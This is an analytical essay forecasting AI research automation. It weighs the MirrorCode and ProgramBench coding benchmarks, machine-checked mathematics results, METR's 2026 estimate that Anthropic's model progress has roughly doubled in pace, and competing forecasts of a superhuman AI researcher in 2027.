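Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would be years to decades. The closest test so far is MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI in which an AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Rein announced the first results in April in *MirrorCode* (2026), and Epoch AI introduced the full benchmark in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The full benchmark has 25 programs, including cryptographic tools and interpreters for programming languages. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the AI never sees while working.

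Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, while two weeks of an engineer's work at $100 an hour would cost $8,000. The AI's best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure, but Epoch AI treats the result as near-perfect.

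Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Every model failed the most complex tasks, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer months.

These results suggest a 50% horizon of weeks to a few months in mid-2026. If it was two months in June, reaching two years by the end of December would take about three and a half doublings, or one every seven weeks. That is much faster than METR's trend, but Greenblatt expected the doublings to speed up. He thinks this has already begun on easily checked tasks, where an AI is better able to notice and fix its mistakes. MirrorCode can't confirm his forecast, because even a perfect score would only show that AI can do projects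 lasting months.

Memorisation may have helped, since the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the originals in training. But the AI rebuilt several programs that it didn't appear to have memorised and failed to rebuild some that it did, so Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results. A bigger problem for forecasters is that rebuilding a program is unusually convenient, because the original can be used to answer every question about what the new one should do. People who commission new software, by contrast, often change their minds once they see it.

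ProgramBench, a similar test that Meta released in May, shows how much the loop depends on time. According to Vetto, an AI gets a program it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has six hours and a thousand steps to write a replacement. The models in the original study spent 23 to 34% of their actions running the program to see what it did. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs, which range from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg. The gotree run in MirrorCode took 14 hours, so ProgramBench's limit would have cut it off before the halfway point. The longest MirrorCode run that Epoch AI describes lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

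### Is checking really the cause?

AI companies train their models on the tasks that are easiest to score, so models may succeed on those tasks more because of practice than because they can check their own work. METR has suggested that AI may do well on MirrorCode both because the tasks have precise specifications that it can check its work against and because it was trained on similar tasks. If practice matters more, AI could do poorly on unfamiliar tasks, even ones that are easy to check.

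*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to distinguish between the explanations. For the study, GPT-5.4 entered each of METR's task environments and scored the task on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether an AI could check its own score with little effort and whether the task needed new ideas. The study then measured whether four models did better or worse on each task than its length would predict. If Greenblatt is right, the models should have done better than predicted on tasks that are easy to check and need few ideas.

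The three properties that the author had named in advance as most promising had only small effects, and one of those effects was in the wrong direction. Only one of the other properties, whether the AI could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's account, because a program can score all of METR's tasks, which makes them too similar to one another to show the effect of easy checking clearly. The yes-or-no scores were also crude, and the author still believes that AI is much stronger on some kinds of task. The author guesses that similarity to the training data and the chance to improve a solution step by step both matter. Greenblatt's account includes both, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

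Work inside AI companies varies more. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon is only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite, and he thought this gap wasn't growing quickly. His claim about the three classes fits these numbers if METR's suite represents the middle class and company work the bottom one. The horizon is 20 times shorter on METR's suite than on the easily checked tasks, which is a much larger gap than the one between METR's suite and company work.

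More recent data make that less certain. Naam's factors of 33 and 41, for work inside OpenAI and Google, are far larger. He compared horizons at 80% reliability and Greenblatt at 50%, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the drop from benchmark tasks to real work may be as large as the one Greenblatt found between his easily checked tasks and METR's. In that case, self-checking would still help, but we couldn't say it matters more than automatic rewards in training.

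OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how uneven AI's abilities are within one company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. A forecaster who assumed that all software is easy to check would have expected a better result on inference code. One possible reason for the failures is that testing such code properly can require expensive hardware. Greenblatt makes a similar point about large training runs, where checking whether a change is correct and efficient takes a costly experiment.

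### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is among the easiest research fields to check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out every step and a small program verifies that each one follows from the others. An AI can use Lean the way it uses the tests for its compiler, except that Lean doesn't miss occasional errors. People only need to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

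Some of the largest results of the autumn were formalisations, in which AI translated existing proofs into Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to formalise it.

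If one person could formalise a page every working day, 15,000 pages would take 60 years. So AI has already completed a project in formal proof of the size that Greenblatt forecast for software. This makes his forecast much easier to believe, though one announced success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. These projects also fit his account because mathematicians had already supplied the main ideas. But the agents couldn't just copy out the published arguments for the classification, because those contained errors, most of them minor.

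New proofs need new ideas, and the results here go beyond what Greenblatt's account would have suggested in April. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with Lean proofs that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches.

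The model had only a single prompt to go on, so it had to choose its own method for most of these problems. This automated the choice of ideas, at least within each problem. But mathematicians had posed the problems, judged them interesting and defined what would count as an answer, and OpenAI had chosen which ones to try. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. Most mathematicians can work seriously on only a few dozen hard problems in a career, so they need to judge in advance which ones they might solve, but a model that can attempt 4,000 has much less need to do so.

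It is less clear who chose the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result of the autumn, because Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge share the credit. The proof does show a limit of automatic checking, because Lean accepts a correct proof however long-winded it is, just as Greenblatt's tests accepted badly written code. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Shortening a proof is also easy to check, because Lean can confirm that each shorter version still works, but it is much harder to score whether people can learn anything from the result.

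The mathematics results therefore weaken the claim that AI can't produce new ideas, but they come from a field where testing an idea takes very few resources. Many ideas in AI research need experiments on scarce chips. If each of 4,000 attempts took a week on a large cluster that could run only one at a time, finishing them all would take 77 years. A company with that constraint needs to know which few ideas to try first, and the mathematics results don't show whether AI can choose them. If Greenblatt is right that taste carries over poorly between fields, practice on theorems may not help much.

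## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

AI's effect on AI research should show up in how fast AI companies improve their models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough public attempt to measure this. Lifland and colleagues say it influenced their latest forecast more than any other single factor.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for models that Anthropic never released, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they didn't ask to try those models themselves.

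By METR's main measurement, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

The interval covers only the error in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test questions, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

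When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. In an index like AECI, each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the results of the models tested on it, so adding models can change the scores of the others. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would favour the smaller estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the larger estimate is probably better.

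Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them. The public can't see much of the evidence for this judgment, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

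In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore have changed METR's estimate but left it uncertain.

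According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, as AI companies usually do for their evaluators. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. These facts show how much such an assessment depends on the company's goodwill, but they give little reason to think the estimate is too high or too low.

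Anthropic's own estimates were already close to METR's. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

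Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. According to Cotra, the company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now passed the factor of 2. The agreement between Anthropic and METR is weaker evidence than it seems, because both looked at the same data.

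### From a doubling to 1.7x

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7x matches what you get by crediting AI with 80% of a doubling in pace. Speed-ups multiply, so each share goes in the exponent. AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for a combined factor of 2. Adding 80% of the extra pace to the original pace would give 1.8x instead, so the choice of method hardly matters.

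The inputs matter much more. The table applies the same formula to the range of paces that wouldn't surprise METR and to different shares for AI.

| Pace compared with the past | AI causes half | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x | 3x |

A forecaster who uses 1.7x as a fixed input leaves out a lot of uncertainty. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4 and an 80% share, for example, AI would be speeding up progress by only 1.3x.

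Even so, saying that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger claim than saying it makes a company's staff 1.7 times as productive. Assume again that algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute, and that labour and the chips for experiments matter equally. If staff work 1.7 times as fast, algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.15 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast with no extra chips, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast, and staff must work almost six times as fast. Cotra would put the required staff speedup higher still, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

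A sixfold uplift is possible only if the work people still do takes no more than a sixth of the time the whole job used to take. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. That is a gain, but people still have to decide which ideas are worth trying and what the results mean.

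The required uplift could also be smaller than six, because that estimate assumes AI doesn't make the code for the chips more efficient. If it does, the company can run more experiments on the same hardware, so progress speeds up without the staff having to work as much faster.

### What the staff report

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra points out that this is close to the tenfold uplift she thinks is now needed to double progress.

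METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and a few enthusiasts can greatly raise an average. If nine people answer 5x and one answers 75x, the average is 12x.

It also isn't clear what such an answer means. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests a strict reading of the 4x that Anthropic's employees reported. Under this reading, the company would value its present situation the same as one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a true 4x very unlikely.

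Employees may have meant something looser. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart of training results in one hour instead of the twelve it would have taken by hand. She could honestly report a 12x speed-up on that task. But if she would never have spent twelve hours on a chart, she has gained much less than eleven hours.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. It found that the staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

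The best-known study is a randomised trial METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. *wunan's Shortform* uses this result to question an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), in which heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x.

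The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting a reported 12x speedup for the same error would give about 8x, which is still very large. But we can't assume that the error stays the same when the tools, the people and the work have all changed. The trial is more useful as evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all than as a way to correct their estimates.

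The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already mentioned newer data on how AI accelerates developers, and the models have improved a lot since then. Such trials also get harder to run as AI gets better, because they need people willing to work without it.

### Code and automated tasks

Records of what employees produce avoid the problem of self-reports but have other faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure ignores quality.

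Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that eight times as much code plausibly makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, because the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2. A logarithm fits if people write the most useful code first and the value of each further line falls in inverse proportion to the amount already written. The additional code is then worth about twice as much as the original code, so the total value roughly triples. If the value of each further line instead falls with the square of the amount already written, the total never doubles, however much code AI writes. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly extra code loses value, which counting lines doesn't measure. Researchers also produce much besides code.

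Anthropic has also shared a chart of the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time, which Lifland and colleagues extrapolate as one of their methods. The chart is more concrete than an employee's guess about overall productivity, but the share of tasks automated can overstate the speedup. If AI automates 80% of tasks and those tasks used to fill 30% of the working week, research becomes at most 1.4 times as fast. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, such as deciding what a large training run should test.

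Heavy use of AI is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads an OpenAI graph as showing that spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day by mid-August. Spending can double without research going twice as fast, though OpenAI evidently thinks these researchers get something valuable for the money.

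### Could something else explain the faster trend?

The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic started to increase its training compute more quickly. METR says it is confident that this was not the cause, and its view deserves a lot of weight because it saw the company's compute data. However, this covers only training compute, and more chips for experiments could also speed up research.

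Another possibility is that one unusually large model raised the scores. Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, and a company can make such a jump once without improving any faster afterwards. METR answers that newer, unreleased models make a lasting change look more plausible. Its faster trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. Models six months after Mythos should therefore be seven or eight points better if Mythos was only a one-time jump, and about fourteen points better if the faster trend is continuing.

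Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but thinks the internal models rule it out. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits well. In that version, scores rise about 1.6 times as fast after Mythos as before it, or about 1.7 times as fast if Mythos took ten weeks to affect Anthropic's research. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. This reading of the chart is reasonable, and it corrects METR's estimate more than it rejects it.

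Anthropic could also have tuned its models to the benchmarks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of comments, points out that the change also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary ECI, so the company's choice of internal tests can't fully explain it. But training aimed at benchmarks in general could raise both indices. METR only partly addresses this possibility. In interpreting the all-developer estimate, it allows that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals do, and it considered evidence besides benchmarks, though much of that is redacted. It also says that the connection between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

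METR adds that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated: models already score near the top. This makes the index sensitive to small differences in scores. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 97.5% on a benchmark implies about seven times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 52.5%. A few questions with wrong answer keys can therefore affect the estimated pace.

nostalgebraist's own explanation, from a comment in November 2026, is harder to dismiss. The ECI of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. These are models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the change turned out to be almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 and then a very similar one in late 2025. Each company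 sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

If so, the historical rate in METR's comparison was low because Anthropic had not yet caught up, and AI's help with research explains much less than 80% of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that it could be wrong if the historical rate was unusually slow. It also says that other factors probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began, but it attributes the pace in October 2026 mostly to AI. But OpenAI's models also kept improving at their new pace after 2024, so Anthropic's continued fast progress doesn't show that the cause has changed. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that it has. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be strong evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI has already adopted reinforcement learning.

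In revenue data, a change in which company leads can look like an acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

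Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

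## Why could the earliest dates be only months away?

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast at the AI Futures Project, a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

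METR's figures were unlikely under Lifland and colleagues' model. Even the fastest of the August distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. They calculate that a 1.7x speedup from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their own fast scenario.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He said this in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from 16 November. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which is harder to reach than a SAR. If developers don't slow down, his chance of a SAR by November 2027 must therefore be at least that high, and is probably higher.

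Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a SAR in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used six methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Date for a SAR |
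|---|---|---|
| Research taste in a straight line | The recent pace continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of automated tasks keeps rising as it has | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
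| Davidson's toy model | Software can improve itself ever faster without more chips | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | AI is speeding up progress 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the simplest. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI's research taste is three standard deviations below that of the best human researcher and used to gain two a year. It would catch up in 18 months at the old pace, or in nine months at twice that pace. The project's own inputs give a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in those inputs. The method assumes only that the present pace will last and that taste will keep rising along with AI's other abilities, so it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

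Extrapolating Anthropic's automation chart gives a date of late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal data and got a similar result: Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of the year. Both forecasts rely on the trend continuing to near full automation, where it is least reliable, because a share of tasks can't rise above 100% and the last few tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

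The fourth method starts from the factor by which uplift grows with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If uplift went from 1x to 12x over 29 points, each point multiplied it by about 1.09. If it was already 2x at the start, each point multiplied it by only 1.06. Lifland and colleagues think this factor has been rising, and they extend the rise in a straight line. They get December 2027 if the uplift reported by staff is accurate, and July 2027 if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, because the whole gain would then have come in the past year. This extrapolation is risky because small errors in the early figures have a large effect on the result.

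Davidson's toy model applies only if a software-only singularity is possible, and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he came to see it as much more likely that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks the explosion still may or may not happen.

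### Keeping only the runs that match

The February 2027 date comes from the full AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues left the model and its inputs unchanged, but kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In half of those runs, a SAR arrives by February 2027.

If less than 4% of runs reach 1.7x by November, at most 400 out of 10,000 can pass this filter, and those that do are unusual. In the median passing run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

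The SAR came later when Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. Runs that match only the November figure usually grew faster over the summer than runs that match both, so they were on course to grow faster afterwards too.

Filtering also treats the measurement as certain. A forecaster might have given a 4% chance that the acceleration would reach 1.7x. Suppose an assessment like METR's would produce that figure 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real acceleration were much smaller. After reading the assessment, the forecaster should give 1.7x only a 25% chance. If the forecaster had started at 15%, the chance would rise to 59%.

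The original 4% was probably too low. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But if the model was wrong about how likely this acceleration was, it may also be wrong about what happens next, which makes February 2027 the least reliable of the six dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. They also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

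### How small differences move the date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) extrapolates coding uplift by assuming that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. We can apply the same arithmetic to AI-attributable acceleration.

If AI was speeding up progress 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, the gain over 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. That is about 1.8 doublings (log₂ 3.5), or one every 3.3 months. Reaching 10x requires a gain of 9, which is another 3.7 doublings, or about 12 months at that rate. If the acceleration instead went from 1.15x to 1.3x, the gain doubled once in six months, and reaching 10x would take 4.9 more doublings, or 29 months.

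| May 2026 | November 2026 | Gain doubles every | 10x arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.1 months | in 8 months (July 2027) |
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 3.3 months | in 12 months (November 2027) |
| 1.3x | 1.7x | 4.9 months | in 18 months (May 2028) |
| 1.4x | 1.7x | 7.4 months | in 27 months (February 2029) |
| 1.15x | 1.3x | 6 months | in 29 months (April 2029) |

These are naive extrapolations. Each draws a curve through two rough estimates and assumes that progress meets no obstacles. Cotra similarly writes that the "naive extrapolation" of METR's result gives superintelligence within a year. The 10x mark is also arbitrary. It represents a takeoff that is well under way but doesn't define a milestone.

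The table is more useful for showing how uncertain the date is. The first four rows have the same acceleration in November and differ only in the figure for May. Raising that figure from 1.1x to 1.4x delays the 10x mark by 19 months. Nobody measured AI's contribution in May precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The 12-month case would also require a huge amount of progress. As the pace rose from 1.7x to 10x, the field would make more than four years of progress at the old rate in a single year. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would grow more than 10,000-fold in that year. New chips might contribute a factor of three, as in an ordinary year, so better algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of several thousand. That isn't impossible, but it would have to happen while people were still doing part of the research.

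### How far along are we now?

The last row of the table is a serious possibility. Mowshowitz says that before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and there are still arguments that the true figure is in that region.

Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR did not rule out this extra compute as a cause. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If AI caused half of a doubling, it contributed 1.4x instead of 1.7x.

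*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests what AI company employees say about how much AI speeds up their work. It uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this equation, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

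OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's equation, losing 30% of compute reduces progress by about 15%, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. Tadepalli calculates that researchers working that much faster would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x, though he expects the true figure to be higher.

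AI's total contribution should be higher than the survey's figure, because the question measures only what newer models have added and leaves out what researchers already gained from GPT-5.2. The answers also come from a different company. Even so, people probably think more carefully about how many chips they would give up than about a multiple they report in a Slack poll, so the survey is a good reason to doubt the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI's contribution today were only 1.1x, the 10x mark would be 6.5 doublings away instead of 3.7.

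Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, although its internal models were apparently weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company's pace depended mostly on how good its internal models were, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because a company with plenty of chips can catch up in other ways and outsiders don't know how the companies' internal models compare.

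### Private models and vague milestones

Outsiders see progress late because companies can keep new models private. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the historical pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, keeping a model private for three months hides six months of progress at the old rate. A company could therefore have a SAR for some time before anyone else could confirm it.

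Even the company's own measurements lag behind its models. dprkay points out that researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the next models then need time to train. dprkay guesses that algorithmic improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up in a finished model. October's pace may therefore reflect what the company's models could do in the spring or summer. If so, the newest models have not yet had their full effect, and the earliest dates could be closer than the present pace suggests.

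It will also be hard to say exactly when a milestone arrives. Mowshowitz writes that recursive self-improvement won't begin at a fixed time. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test whether it has a SAR. It might prefer AI for tuning training methods in March, for designing experiments in August, and for deciding what to study only the following year. Two well-informed people could therefore date its SAR nine months apart. That difference hardly matters for a milestone expected in the 2040s, but it is most of the remaining time for one expected in 2027.

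Paul Christiano says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away, but he doesn't claim to know which. He said this in an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### What sets a minimum

A SAR in February 2027 would almost certainly be a model that a company already has or is training, since the largest training runs take three months or more. By the end of 2027 there is time for about four such runs in a row, and for more rounds of reinforcement learning on existing models. Training time therefore makes a SAR unlikely in the next few months but doesn't rule one out in late 2027.

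Experiments add another delay. O'Shei argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that validating an idea takes cluster time, power and clean data, however fast engineers work. The length of the delay depends on whether experiments can run at the same time. If each experiment takes two weeks, a company with enough chips can test twenty separate ideas in two weeks. But ten experiments that each depend on the previous result take twenty weeks, no matter how many AI researchers are available.

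Heavy AI use also takes money and chips. By dprkay's reading, spending by OpenAI's heaviest users doubled every five weeks over the summer. If that continued, it would rise from $7,500 to more than $7 million a day per user within a year. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable, even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price. Companies can reduce waste, but they can't keep increasing their use of each model this quickly, so most further uplift will have to come from better models. dprkay also thinks reinforcement learning may already take up too much of training compute for its share to double again.

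However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves considerable weight because METR saw far more of the relevant data than any of its critics did. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that chips won't run short or only saw no sign of a shortage yet.

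Davidson thinks the acceleration so far already rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which hold that research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. If they were right, speeding up labour without speeding up the growth of compute should have achieved little. He accepts that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, or that new algorithms may only help at ever larger scales of training. His argument also assumes that compute growth hasn't accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, the past year is much weaker evidence of how far labour can speed up research without more compute. If a company got those chips by moving them from other uses, it will eventually have none left to move.

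Getting from a SAR to a TED-AI would also take some minimum time. Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI research and has no evidence about the next step, matching experts in every other field, which may require data from outside AI companies. Even if that step is easy, a SAR that arrived in August 2027 would have only four or five months to produce a TED-AI by the end of the year, including at least one round of training. A 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore requires either a SAR in the first half of 2027 or a very smooth transition.

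### Do the forecasts rely on too few points?

Almost all the evidence for an accelerating trend comes from one company's models over about a year. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated how much progress had sped up on its internal index, and the result depended on which model it treated as the start of the faster trend. The speedup was 1.9-fold starting from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold starting from the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6.

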